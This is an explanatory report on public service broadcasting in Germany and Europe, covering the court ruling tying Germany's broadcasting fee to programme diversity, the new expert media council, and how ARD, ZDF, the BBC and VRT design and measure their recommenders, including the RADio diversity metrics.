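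### When a lack of diversity could affect the fee

Every household in Germany owes a broadcasting fee of €18.36 a month, whether or not anyone there watches or listens. A woman in Bavaria refused to pay because she thought the public broadcasters served those in power and did not offer diverse and balanced programmes. The Bavarian Administrative Court ruled that the opportunity to use the programmes was enough to justify the fee, so it didn't need to examine their quality. She could file a programme complaint.

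The Federal Administrative Court disagreed on 15 October 2025, ruling that the fee could become unconstitutional if the broadcasters grossly failed to provide diverse and balanced programmes (Meese 2025, *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure*). Individuals still can't withhold payment just because they dislike some programmes. In a commentary summarised in Leibniz-HBI's *An “As Long As” in Broadcasting Law?*, the lawyers Tobias Mast and Wolfgang Schulz said the ruling linked the duty to pay to the long-term diversity and balance of programming.

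The standard is very demanding:

| Element | What the court requires |
|---|---|
| Failure | Clear and regular shortcomings in the range and balance of subjects and opinions |
| Output | Everything that all the public broadcasters offer on television, on radio and online |
| Period | At least two years, ending with the period of the disputed bill and excluding anything before 18 July 2018 |
| Evidence | Normally an expert report that meets scientific standards |
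| Insufficient grounds | Criticism of single subjects, partisan presenters or programmes, low public acceptance |

The start date is the date of an earlier Constitutional Court judgment, which found that the public got adequate value for the fee. If a court became convinced that the broadcasters had grossly failed since then, it would have to refer the question to the Constitutional Court.

The court considered the output of all the broadcasters together because everyone in Germany can receive all of it, so one broadcaster can cover what another leaves out. This is a reasonable way to judge what people get for the fee, though most ZDF viewers would never hear a view that only a regional radio station covered.

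A researcher could study two years of broadcasting by taking a sample. Suppose 90 channels broadcast around the clock. They would produce almost 1.6 million hours in two years, but coders who examined 1,000 hours chosen at random could estimate how common a feature is to within about three percentage points. More of the sample would have to come from news and discussion programmes, because random hours would contain a lot of music. The Federal Administrative Court thought that plaintiffs could meet its standard of evidence, but it described diversity and balance as targets that broadcasters can only approximate. It gave no figure for how large a shortfall counts as a gross failure, so two careful experts could count the same programmes and disagree about whether the broadcasters had grossly failed.

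The court sent the Bavarian woman's case back for re-examination and didn't indicate that it thought the broadcasters had failed. Other courts have since applied its standard. In November 2025 a court in Lüneburg found that studies of coverage of the war in Ukraine and of economic policy weren't enough. In February 2026 the administrative court in Ansbach dismissed the challenge, over two bills of €63.08 each, that cited the Mainz study. It objected that the study covered only three months and nine formats, a fraction of the total output. It also ruled that neither the number of programme complaints nor low public acceptance could prove a gross failure.

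The man also argued that he couldn't reasonably be expected to prove his case without the broadcasters' internal documents. The court replied that the programmes themselves mattered and that anyone could watch them. It added that the burden stayed the same even if a broadcaster later deleted some of its material. Anyone planning such a case therefore has to start recording well before the bill arrives. The man had announced a large expert report, but the court would not wait for it because he hadn't said who would write it or when.

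Few households would pay for a two-year study to avoid a bill of €63, but a campaign group could pool money from many people who object to the fee, and one successful case would affect everyone. Broadcasters can commission expertise more easily. In May 2026, Stark, Maurer and colleagues wrote *Vielfalt und Ausgewogenheit als Maßstab von Medienqualität*, an expert report on diversity and balance as standards of media quality, for Bayerischer Rundfunk, the ARD member that the man in Ansbach had sued.

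A separate dispute is about the size of the fee. An independent commission estimates how much money the broadcasters need, but several states refused to follow its latest recommendation. ARD and ZDF took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which Jäckel expects to rule in spring 2027.

### The expert media council

In December 2025 a reform treaty created a media council to assess whether ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio together fulfil their remit. Its members are experts, unlike those of the lay councils that supervise the broadcasters. Under the section of the media treaty that set it up (Medienstaatsvertrag, *Einsetzung eines Medienrates, Auftragsbericht*), the ARD councils jointly elect two of its six members, the ZDF and Deutschlandradio councils elect one each, and the heads of the state governments appoint the other two. The members don't take instructions from anyone, but the supervisory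 councils choose four of them, and a harsh report could reflect badly on those councils too.

The council first met on 11 February 2026, according to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, which hosts its office. In April its members elected Nathalie Wappler, then outgoing director of the Swiss broadcaster SRF, as chair. The university's *Media Council Begins Work Under Nathalie Wappler’s Leadership* (2026) lists the other members as four professors and Peter Müller, a former Constitutional Court judge who had earlier led a state government.

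The council must publish a report every two years but can't order a broadcaster to do anything. If it finds faults, the broadcasters have to discuss possible remedies with their own councils, and the experts assess those remedies in their next report. The council plans to publish its first report at the end of 2028, according to *Der Medienrat macht sich Gedanken* (2026), an article in the trade union magazine Menschen Machen Medien, so it would not assess any remedies until about 2030.

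The reform treaty also requires the broadcasters to analyse their own performance against six criteria, including diversity, balance and innovation, and to develop measures that make the results comparable. Wappler calls these analyses the "empirical starting point" for the council's work. The council can't tell the broadcasters which data or methods to use, so it depends heavily on measurements by the organisations it assesses. It has commissioned experts to work out how to measure the criteria, including diversity of subjects, speakers and perspectives. The broadcasters must also hold a continuing dialogue with the public and give the council the main findings, according to the treaty text from Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus.

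The council had two staff posts and a budget of about €583,000 for 2026, including €131,000 for outside help such as expert reports. ZDF's 2025 budget alone was about 4,500 times as large. With its own resources, the council can check the broadcasters' methods and perhaps recode a sample of programmes, but it could hardly monitor all their output itself.

Wappler said the council would take seriously that part of the public finds the broadcasters unbalanced, but would judge them on solid findings and not on "a feeling". This standard fits the Federal Administrative Court's ruling better than the Compass, which uses surveys for most of its evidence on impact and all of its evidence on acceptance. A critical report on two years of output might give plaintiffs some of the expert evidence the court asks for. That could make the broadcasters take the council more seriously, but also make them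 more cautious about the data they provide. In November 2026 Wappler said the comparable figures required by the treaty were still missing, according to *Wappler nimmt ARD und ZDF in die Pflicht* (2026).

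## Recommenders built by ARD, ZDF and the BBC

The Federal Administrative Court assesses diversity across everything Germany's public broadcasters offer, but a person who opens a streaming app sees only a small selection. On the services of ARD, ZDF and the BBC, editors choose part of that selection and recommenders choose the rest. A broadcaster can therefore commission a wide range of programmes and still show each viewer only a narrow part of it.

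### Where a mandate can enter

A typical recommender works in three stages. It first picks a few hundred candidates from the catalogue, because scoring every programme in detail for every user would take too long. It then ranks the candidates, usually by how likely the user is to click on or watch them. Finally, it re-ranks the best ones, moving or removing items to meet other requirements.

A broadcaster can apply its mandate at any stage of recommendation. Suppose an app has 5,000 programmes, picks 200 candidates and shows ten. The broadcaster could reserve 20 of the 200 candidate places for arts programmes, but the ranking might still leave all 20 out of the top ten. It could instead rank by something other than clicks, such as whether viewers will later call a programme worthwhile, if it had enough survey data to predict that. Or it could require at least one arts programme in the final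 ten, which works only if the candidates include one.

Re-ranking can also trade relevance against variety. A common method fills the list one place at a time and gives each remaining programme this score:

(1 − λ) × predicted relevance + λ × difference from the programmes already chosen

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a crime drama ranks first. A second crime drama has a relevance of 0.85 and a difference of 0.1, while a documentary about prisons has a relevance of 0.70 and a difference of 0.9. If λ is 0.1, the second drama scores 0.775 and the documentary 0.72, so the drama ranks second. If λ is 0.2, the documentary ranks second, with 0.74 to the drama's 0.70. A duty to offer diverse programmes doesn't specify λ, so whoever sets it makes an editorial decision for every user at once.

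### ZDF's metrics

In *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms*, a 2022 conference talk, ZDF's developers acknowledged that "there is no easy way to directly measure values as such". They chose metrics as proxies for those values and published them in model cards, which briefly describe an algorithm and its data. The metrics apply to individual recommenders, whereas the ZDF Compass assesses the whole broadcaster.

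*Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023) lists coverage, novelty, diversity and serendipity, and mentions that ZDF had recently added popularity. It defines the first four in words, without formulas. The formula for popularity bias below is ARD's. The others are common in research on recommenders, including *Current Challenges and Visions in Music Recommender Systems Research* (2017).

| Metric | What ZDF asks | Formula | Example |
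|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the catalogue appears? | Different items recommended to anyone ÷ items available | 700 of 1,000 programmes: 70% |
| Novelty | How often does niche content appear? | Average of −log₂(p), where p is the share of users who have watched the item | Watched by 1 in 4: 2 points; by 1 in 1,024: 10 points |
| Diversity | How diverse is the content? | Average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs in a list | Similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1: 0.6 |
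| Serendipity | How often is content outside the user's known interests? | Items both unexpected and useful ÷ items in the list | 4 of 10 unexpected, 1 of those useful: 10% |
| Popularity bias | Added later | Recommendations among the 2% most popular items ÷ all recommendations | 8 of 10: 80% |

Software measures how similar two programmes are by turning their descriptions into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. The usual measure, cosine similarity, ranges from −1 to 1, so diversity, calculated as 1 minus similarity, ranges from 0 to 2, as in *A Distributed and Accountable Approach to Offline Recommender Systems Evaluation* (2018).

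Coverage is measured across all of a service's recommendations, and diversity within a single list. If ten viewers each have a different favourite genre and are recommended nothing else, the service can cover its entire catalogue with hardly any diversity in each list.

Serendipity is the hardest of the five to define, because both "unexpected" and "useful" need definitions. ZDF compares a recommendation with the user's earlier interests. *A Distributed and Accountable Approach to Offline Recommender Systems Evaluation* instead discards whatever a "primitive" recommender would also have suggested and checks how good the remaining suggestions are. The choice of definition can change the result. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) compared a news recommender with editors' rankings and found that the editors' rankings were more serendipitous in their topics and authors, but found no significant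 difference in the sections the articles came from.

More obscure programmes score higher on novelty, whatever the reason for their obscurity, but a broadcaster may still have good reasons to promote them. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) explains that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK has many valuable historical and non-mainstream programmes that users rarely discover. In one of the paper's tests, a standard recommender covered 122 of 200 items, but only 109 when just correct recommendations were counted. Counting only correct recommendations prevents a recommender from raising its coverage by showing programmes to people who don't want them.

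ZDF's remit also includes objectivity, impartiality and balance, which none of the five metrics measures. A list with documentaries about pensions, farming and schools would score well on diversity even if they all favoured the same party. Researchers have proposed other metrics for viewpoints. The five metrics also don't measure whether people see anything in common, although bringing a country together is a traditional aim of public broadcasting. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* describes a metric for this called commonality.

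By September 2023, half of the viewing that began on the start page of ZDF's streaming service came from automatic recommendations. ZDF aimed to automate and personalise nearly the whole service while complying with its remit. According to Grün, viewers used 20% of the catalogue through automatic recommendations every day. This measure is stricter than ordinary coverage because it counts only programmes that somebody used.

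ZDF also tried algorithms called bandits, which mostly show items that have done well so far but give some places to others to find out whether people want them, so that the recommender doesn't rely entirely on past behaviour. ZDF had found earlier that "mechanical diversity", such as adding randomness or forcing different programmes into a list, also improved its business measures. The mandate and engagement may therefore conflict less than broadcasters fear, at least for small amounts of variety, though the presentation gives no figures for the size of the benefit. It reports that a bandit put 150 different items a day in prominent positions, but not how many the editors had put there.

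Each part of ZDF's app has its own algorithm and measures, an approach Grün summarises as "One remit, many metrics". This makes sense because a viewer who finishes an episode probably wants the next one, not a surprise. But if every row has different goals, each team can meet its own while the page as a whole still offers a narrow range of programmes. A target for everything a user sees in a week would help prevent that.

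### ARD's field test

ARD's streaming service reaches about 2.7 million people a day. In spring 2025, ARD spent two weeks comparing three personalised recommenders with two simple alternatives. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 109,318 logged-in users, who received 1,429,439 recommendations. Most of the researchers worked for ARD.

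The personalised methods learned from each user's last 500 actions within the previous 90 days:

- Nearest neighbours treats two programmes as similar if the same people watch them, and recommends those closest to what the user has watched.
- Matrix factorisation describes every user and programme with 600 numbers, and combines them to predict what the user will watch.
- The neural network learns to fill in missing items in viewing histories.

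Each of these served 30% of users. Another 5% saw random selections from a list that editors compiled, and the last 5% saw programmes drawn at random from everything the service could recommend. All five groups had the same business rules, which are fixed instructions for filtering or reordering recommendations. These rules removed programmes the user had already watched, news older than 48 hours, and every episode of a series except the first.

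The click-through rate is the share of recommendations that users clicked. The playback rate is the average share of a programme that they played.

| Method | Click-through rate | Playback rate | Coverage | Diversity | Popularity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
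| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

Nearest neighbours, the simplest personalised method, did best of the three on every measure except diversity. Its lead in playback was statistically significant but modest, and its lead in clicks could be due to chance. It took 14 minutes to train, compared with nearly four hours for the neural network. On these results, ARD did not have to give up coverage to gain engagement, contrary to what broadcasters and researchers often expect.

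ARD would have chosen the neural network if it had relied on historical data. Before the live test, it checked how well each method predicted the most recent fifth of users' viewing from the earlier part. The neural network scored highest on all four accuracy measures, though narrowly. A test like this can give a model a high score for predicting what people would have found anyway, and it can't show how they would have reacted to programmes the app never offered them.

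The results for the editors' list are a poor guide to what editors can do. ARD did not update the list during the two weeks, whereas editors normally respond to the news and to new programmes. The list got more clicks than random selection, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and people played a smaller share of the programmes they chose from it. Editors also usually aim such a list at a broad audience, so its popularity bias of 98% is unsurprising.

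The diversity column also has a problem. Hauck and colleagues define diversity as average similarity, which would make the highest-scoring lists the least diverse, but they interpret high scores as more diverse. Random selection has the highest score, as it should if the column shows average difference, so they probably subtracted similarity from one and left this out of the description. Under the written definition, nearest neighbours would be the most diverse method and random selection the least. The personalised methods differ by only 0.03 in any case, so this column shouldn't decide which one to use.

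Coverage refers only to items that the service could recommend, which excluded later episodes of a series and old news. Under random selection, 44.5% of recommendations were among the most popular 2% of ARD's whole pool of content, so the recommendable items can't have made up more than about 4.5% of that pool. Covering 78.6% of them therefore meant reaching at most about 3.5% of everything ARD had online. Most of the rest may be later episodes that viewers would reach from the first one, but the coverage figure doesn't show how well the recommender used the archive.

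Random selection did best on coverage, diversity and popularity bias, but users clicked on fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions. A broadcaster that pursued only those three metrics would end up recommending programmes at random. These metrics can still be useful alongside a measure of what people choose to watch.

A better measure might count how many less popular programmes people start. If users click on popular and less popular recommendations at the same rate, 100,000 random recommendations would produce about 530 clicks on programmes outside the top 2%. Nearest neighbours would produce about 800, because its users click four times as often. The real numbers could differ, since people probably click more on popular programmes, but ARD could calculate them from its own data. ARD has also published a dataset from the service, so outsiders may be able to try similar measures.

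ARD's test did not measure whether viewers became better informed or how many news and culture programmes they saw, so a recommender could score well on every measure by offering a wide selection of little-known crime dramas.

### The BBC's editorial tests

The BBC's recommender team has had no agreed set of public service metrics to optimise, so editors have tested its recommenders by hand before launch. The editors work with data scientists, who build the systems, and product managers, who decide what the systems are for.

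When the team chooses an algorithm, data scientists explain the trade-offs, such as higher accuracy but lower coverage, and colleagues from the service that will use it decide whether these are acceptable. Editors then check how much content is available and how well it is labelled. They also list items to stress-test the recommender, such as ones on political, legal or distressing subjects. A prototype makes recommendations from sample content, and editors score and comment on each one. Data scientists change the algorithm or add business rules, and the editors score it again, until the scores reach a set threshold. The team then monitors the recommender, which must stay above a quality threshold for several weeks in a row before release.

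Some of the rules limit when an item can appear. In *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025), an editor says the BBC doesn't exclude content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but shows it only when it is "very relevant and appropriate". Two acceptable items can also be offensive together, such as a comedy set on an aeroplane placed below a report of a crash. Editors are well suited to finding such combinations, which a click-through rate might not reveal.

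The tests, like a complaints procedure, are better at detecting unsuitable items than missing subjects. Editors also can't check every combination of items that millions of users will see.

In 2024 the team acknowledged that it still judged live recommenders by click-through rate, which it regarded as only a rough guide to what the BBC values. The editorial threshold therefore sets a minimum, and clicks measure success above it. If the threshold is 70, for example, a version that editors score at 75 and another they score at 95 both pass, and the BBC would have reason to prefer the first if it attracts more clicks. The team was considering measuring how often people return, but return visits are also a form of engagement.

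The BBC has made stronger public promises since then. In its March 2024 strategy, it said it would build its algorithms around "values of impartiality, breadth and depth" (quoted by Iordache and colleagues). But in interviews that spring, its managers put growth first. The chief product officer said an algorithm should first find out what people like, then show them the BBC's breadth after it had "earned our place". The director of iPlayer worried that the BBC would look out of date if it tried too hard to push certain programmes.

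BBC managers justified growth by the broadcaster's duty to serve everyone, much as ZDF treats usage as a precondition for its other goals. This is a fair argument for attracting people who rarely use the BBC, because the BBC can't broaden the viewing of someone who has left, but it is a weaker argument for getting an extra hour from someone who already watches every day. The BBC could distinguish the two kinds of growth by measuring how many more people it reaches rather than how many more clicks it gets.

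Metrics for optimising public service values were still a research gap in October 2025, according to *The personalisation dilemma in public service media* (2025) from the Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures. The BBC hosts the centre, but the centre speaks only for itself. The paper also cited a report that found personalised recommendations on British public service streaming platforms were making arts, international and religious programmes less prominent.

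Iordache and colleagues found no specific requirements for the BBC's algorithms in British policy, although Ofcom expects the BBC to explain how it balances editors' choices with personalised ones. After attending the launch of another report on public service streaming in July 2025, the former BBC editor Roger Bolton wrote in *Public service streaming platforms should promote public service content* (2025) that regulators and policymakers were "not up-to-speed" with what broadcasters were doing.

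### A mandated taste score in Flanders

VRT, the public broadcaster for Dutch-speaking Flanders in Belgium, had a more specific duty, because its 2021 to 2025 contract with the Flemish government required a recommender that broadens people's tastes. To measure taste, VRT created a score based on how evenly a user's viewing is spread over six categories, most of them genres. The score runs from 0 for someone who watches only fiction to 100 for someone who divides their viewing equally among the six categories.

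The media regulator reported that the score doubled between September and December 2022 among users who had low scores when the new service started. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the taste-broadening algorithm worked. People with few recorded views may score low by chance, and their scores will tend to rise as they watch more. The regulator also credited the editors' own selections with part of the increase. A comparison group without the algorithm would have shown how much of the increase the algorithm caused.

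The score can also rise when viewing changes for the worse. A viewer who watches 60 hours of news a month and nothing else scores 0. If the same person switches to one hour in each of six categories, the score rises to 100, although news viewing has fallen from 60 hours to one. The score does not distinguish between programmes in the same category either. A VRT director said that a programme about how sport builds communities had the same value in the algorithm as a football match, and wanted to give the community programme more weight. This would bring the measure closer to VRT's mission, but staff would have to decide how much public value each programme has.

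The duty did make VRT build something it might otherwise have put off. A market researcher at VRT told Iordache and colleagues that "it would be much easier if we were a commercial organisation", which could simply give people more of what they already watch. However, the manager of the streaming service said data staff no longer talked much about the algorithm, because it was "doing its job" and they had other priorities. Another manager said it wasn't clear which performance measure VRT was really looking at. VRT's new contract, for 2026 to 2030, still requires it to use algorithms and other tools to guide people towards a diverse media experience.

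### Six services tested from outside

Broadcasters don't publish detailed data on how they personalise their services, according to *Streaming Public Service Television*, a brief from the European research project PSM-AP. Researchers therefore have to observe the services as users do.

*Not That Personal* (2026) tested six streaming services: the BBC's iPlayer, VRT MAX, Denmark's DRTV, Italy's RaiPlay, Poland's TVP VOD and RTBF Auvio, which serves French-speaking Belgium. On each service, the researchers used one account to watch only quiz and game shows, one to watch only crime series and one to watch only documentaries. They watched nothing on a fourth account, for comparison. On the first three, they watched at least two or three programmes a week and marked some as favourites, starting three to four weeks before a trial run in September 2023 and continuing until November. They then saved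 pictures of every account's front page each evening from 13 to 19 November.

They looked for changes in the main banner, new rows of programmes that matched the account's viewing, and different programmes within existing rows. Only iPlayer showed strong personalisation:

| Service | Extra rows on the accounts that watched programmes | How far the front page followed their viewing |
|---|---|---|
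| iPlayer | 4 | Banner, new rows and existing rows all changed |
| DRTV | 11 | Some rows matched, but crime and documentary accounts saw much the same ones |
| VRT MAX | 3 to 5 | Banner differed from the comparison account but was the same for all three genres |
| RaiPlay | 3 | Only loosely |
| TVP VOD | 1 | Only loosely |
| RTBF Auvio | None | Hardly at all |

Many of the extra rows were practical, such as a list of programmes to continue watching. Others only looked personalised. RaiPlay showed a row of series for people who had watched the drama *Mare fuori*, but none of the accounts had it in their viewing history. TVP VOD showed a "Recommended for you" row even to the account with no viewing history.

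The fear that algorithms would trap viewers in a narrow range of programmes was therefore premature for the front pages of most of these services. Staff explained that personalisation costs money and needs consistent programme labels, and that their organisations wanted to keep editorial control. Even on iPlayer, editors chose much of the home page.

The iPlayer results are less reassuring. The recommendation rows stayed almost entirely within the genre each account had watched, with no overlap between accounts, though they suited the quiz account less well. The BBC's lead data scientist for recommenders said that editors, rather than algorithms, provided the unexpected choices. iPlayer had the most capable personalisation and used it to offer more of the same, in line with what the BBC's managers said about growth. VRT's duty to broaden tastes had little visible effect on its front page.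 It may have had an effect elsewhere in the app, or one too subtle to show up in this test.

The test had other limits. Hardly anyone watches a single genre, so the accounts may have received narrower recommendations than a normal viewer would. They also watched only two or three programmes a week, which gave the algorithm little to learn from. The researchers examined only front pages on laptops, while many recommendations appear after a programme ends. The test also left out ARD and ZDF, and by 2023 ZDF was already relying heavily on automatic recommendations.

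The findings are also three years old. DRTV has since made users log in, RaiPlay has a new algorithm that personalises more, and since October 2024 VRT has used a bandit algorithm to adjust its banner to the time of day and the device. All six organisations were working towards more personalisation. In Germany, ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio are developing a shared technical system, Streaming OS. D64's *Stellungnahme ZDF Drei Stufen Test* (2026), a response to a ZDF proposal, welcomed the project and called for user profiles that work across the broadcasters. Shared profiles could show whether someone who watches only crime series on ZDF also watches documentaries on ARD, but they would also put more information about each viewer in one place.

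### Closed catalogues and open platforms

Public broadcasters have an advantage over social media companies because their recommenders choose from programmes that editors have already commissioned or checked. A bad recommendation on iPlayer may be boring, badly timed or repetitive, but it is unlikely to be a scam. A smaller catalogue also limits how narrow the recommendations can become. *Not That Personal* cites a BBC editor who said the broadcaster didn't have enough programmes to send people far down a "rabbit hole".

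On a platform where anyone can post, the same metrics could do harm. Random selection from ARD's catalogue gives people programmes they don't want, but random selection from a video platform's recent uploads would also give them spam and dangerous advice. Higher coverage and novelty would mean showing more of this material, so an open platform would need to assess quality before pursuing coverage. Favouring popular items, which ARD wants to do less, may help an open platform filter out some of the bad material, though it also helps popular falsehoods spread.

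People who post on open platforms also respond to the algorithm. If a platform rewarded novelty, an uploader could publish the same video under hundreds of new accounts, each with almost no audience. If it measured diversity from descriptions, uploaders could add unusual topics to the text. A broadcaster's producers might exaggerate their labels too, but there are far fewer producers than uploaders, and editors can check the labels.

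ARD's methods transfer to other platforms more easily than its results. Any platform can test a complex model against a simple one with real users, and include random selection to learn which metrics a useless recommender can score highest on. It can also hold back a new version until reviewers have tested it on difficult material, as the BBC does. But reviewers on an open platform could cover only a tiny share of what people post, and most posts would be new by the time the test ended.

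## Diversity metrics derived from theories of democracy

None of ZDF's five recommender metrics measures whether people see a range of viewpoints. Sanne Vrijenhoek, Natali Helberger and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have developed metrics that try to measure this for news. They first asked what role news should play in a democracy, then wrote formulas to match the different answers. Because they published both steps, a critic can reject a formula and still accept the democratic value behind it.

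### Four models of democracy

In 2019 Helberger, a legal scholar, described how a recommender might work under four models of democracy. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turned the models into requirements:

- Under the liberal model, people know best what they need. The recommender follows their interests and reading level, though it should still tell them about major issues, especially at elections. Otherwise they may read mostly celebrity news if they like.
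- Under the participatory model, citizens share responsibility for the common good. Everyone should see the same important topics, in articles they can follow, and common opinions should get more space than rare ones.
- Under the deliberative model, people should weigh opposing arguments and look for agreement. Opinions get equal space, and calm, impartial articles come first.
- Under the critical model, news should challenge inequalities of power. The recommender gives prominence to marginalised people and to emotional or provocative writing.

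Suppose a government plans to close small rural hospitals. A liberal recommender might not show a football fan anything about it. A participatory one would make sure the fan saw the news, perhaps in a short, plain article. A deliberative one would add the best arguments on each side, and a critical one might lead with an angry column by a hospital cleaner.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues think each media organisation should choose a model that fits its mission, or adapt one, and they don't rank the models. A public broadcaster's mandate may support several. The BBC's news purpose, for example, calls for impartial coverage, which fits the deliberative model, and for active citizens, which fits the participatory one.

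### Five metrics

The 2020 paper proposed five metrics:

- Calibration measures how far the recommendations differ from what the user has read before, in topic or in complexity. A score of 0 is a perfect match.
- Fragmentation measures how little the news stories shown to different users overlap. It is 0 if everyone sees the same stories and 1 if they have none in common.
- Activation measures how emotional the recommended articles are, compared with all the articles available.
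- Representation measures how far the mix of opinions differs from a chosen reference mix.
- Alternative voices measures how often the recommended articles mention people from minority or marginalised groups, compared with how often the available articles do.

The desired result depends on the model:

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
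| Calibration (complexity) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation: reference mix | – | All available articles | Equal shares | Inverse of available articles |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A fragmentation score of 0.9 would therefore suit a liberal recommender but count against a participatory or deliberative one. The table gives no fragmentation target for the critical model, but the paper's text recommends a low score because inequalities of power concern society as a whole.

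### Comparing two distributions

The original formulas used different scales, and most of them ignored the order of the list. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced them with one formula, which compares the recommendations with a reference distribution. For representation, this could be the mix of viewpoints in the pool, meaning all the articles the recommender could choose from. The formula uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

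D(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ × [H(P) + H(Q)]

P is the reference distribution, Q is the distribution in the list, and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is higher when the shares are more even. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose 50% of the articles in a pool express viewpoint A, 30% B and 20% C. A list of five has three articles for A, two for B and none for C, which makes its shares 60%, 40% and 0%. The average of the two distributions is 55%, 35% and 10%. The entropy is 1.3367 bits for the average, 1.4855 for the pool and 0.9710 for the list, so the divergence is about 0.108 bits. RADio reports the square root, 0.33, because it has the mathematical properties of a distance.

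Readers are more likely to see the top of a list, so RADio weights each item by 1 divided by its rank. The five weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. If the three A articles come first, A has 80% of the total weight. If the two B articles come first, B has 66%. The table gives the divergence in bits from three reference distributions:

| List | Weighted shares of A, B and C | From the pool (50, 30, 20) | From equal shares | From the inverse of the pool (19, 32, 48) |
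|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rank weights | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.108 | 0.197 | 0.324 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.133 | 0.252 | 0.397 |
| B, B, A, A, A | 34%, 66%, 0% | 0.160 | 0.206 | 0.299 |

Putting A first is better if the aim is to reflect the pool, and putting B first is better if the aim is equal shares. The articles and the formula are the same in both cases, so which list counts as more representative depends on the reference distribution. Choosing that distribution is a political decision, which French law makes explicit by requiring proportional speaking time for most of a campaign and equal time at the end of a presidential one.

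The order also matters less here than the missing viewpoint. If an article for C replaced one of the A articles, the unweighted divergence from the pool would fall from 0.108 to about 0.009.

The pool may be skewed. If a newspaper never publishes viewpoint C, a recommendation list without C can match its pool perfectly. An extended version of the paper, by Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), suggests comparing recommendations with other outlets' content or with the parties' shares in government. The formula also treats every pair of categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right one.

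The calibration score also depends on how specific the categories are. Using subcategories such as American football instead of broad ones such as sport raised the average score from about 0.6 to 0.8 for the same recommendations.

### A score without a direction

The common formula created a new problem, because a divergence measures how much two distributions differ but not in which direction. Suppose 20% of the people mentioned in the pool belong to minorities. A list that mentions none of them scores 0.33 for alternative voices, while a list where they make up half of the mentions scores only 0.27. A higher score is better under the critical model, so the list that leaves minorities out ranks above the one that includes them. Under the 2020 version, which was a ratio, these lists would have scored 0 and 4.

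Activation has the same flaw. The deliberative model calls for a low score, but in RADio this only means that the list is about as emotional as the pool. A tabloid with a pool of angry articles could score low by recommending equally angry ones. Publishing the share of minority voices or the average level of emotion alongside each score would fix this.

*D-RDW (2025)* comes closer to a usable specification. It presents target values for the metrics beside the results and ranks recommenders against those targets, so readers can tell whether a high score is good.

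### Labels for people, parties and emotions

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on six weeks of 2019 data from a million users of Microsoft's news site MSN. They compared four neural networks trained to predict clicks with recommending the most popular articles and with choosing articles at random. On representation, the networks had divergence scores between 0.123 and 0.136, while random selection scored 0.258. Random selection also had the highest divergence on every other metric. The representation result is hard to explain, since random lists should resemble the pool on average.

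The labels may be a bigger problem than the formula. The software used mentions of politicians and parties as a stand-in for viewpoints, so an article that only attacks a party would count as representing its views. It measured activation by how positive or negative the wording was, so a delighted restaurant review can score as high as a call to protest. It labelled people as minority voices if it couldn't link them to a Wikipedia page, which would include an unknown white businessman but not Barack Obama. The researchers called this rule "largely oversimplified" and said they had no correct labels to check the software against.

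The labelling was also a practical obstacle. According to the notes to *RADio- (2024)*, a stripped-down release of the code, complicated data preparation had made the original slow and hard to reuse.

### What Dutch practitioners meant by diversity

In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who worked on recommenders at Dutch public media organisations: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. They gave each person 15 items from their organisation's field and asked them to pick a diverse set of five while thinking aloud. They deliberately did not define diversity in the instructions.

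All but one of the participants tried to balance topics or categories, which is close to what ordinary diversity metrics measure. They disagreed about much else:

- The broadcaster wanted people to recognise themselves in its programmes and also to meet people unlike themselves. One employee used "diversity" for giving users different recommendations and "pluralism" for showing several perspectives on a topic, and said colleagues mixed the two up.
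- The news organisation relied on journalists to include several perspectives in each story, and had not built diversity into its recommender.
- At the library, some staff were happy for people to read only comics and others wanted to steer them towards more literary books. One wanted recommendations to compensate for a catalogue dominated by white American men.

Some participants thought a single item, such as a political programme with guests from most major parties, could be diverse. Five such programmes would offer a wide range of views, but a metric that rewards differences between items might score them low because they resemble one another.

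Twelve interviews can't show how common each view is, and the choice of 15 items influenced what people mentioned. Eleven of the 12 participants were white and nine were men, so other people might have noticed different gaps. But the interviews show that an instruction to "increase diversity" could lead colleagues in the same building to design different recommenders.

One response is to settle what diversity means before writing any code. Vrijenhoek's doctoral thesis, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (2026), describes four two-hour workshops at the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, where technical, editorial and business staff discussed what their recommender was for and designed metrics to match. Usually a technical team designs the recommender alone and involves editors late.

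### Shared exposure

Low fragmentation means people see the same stories, but the stories could all be about one celebrity. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure whether a whole population gets to know cultural works that editors consider important and neglected, such as films by women or from outside the West. They drew on two principles of public service media, universality and diversity.

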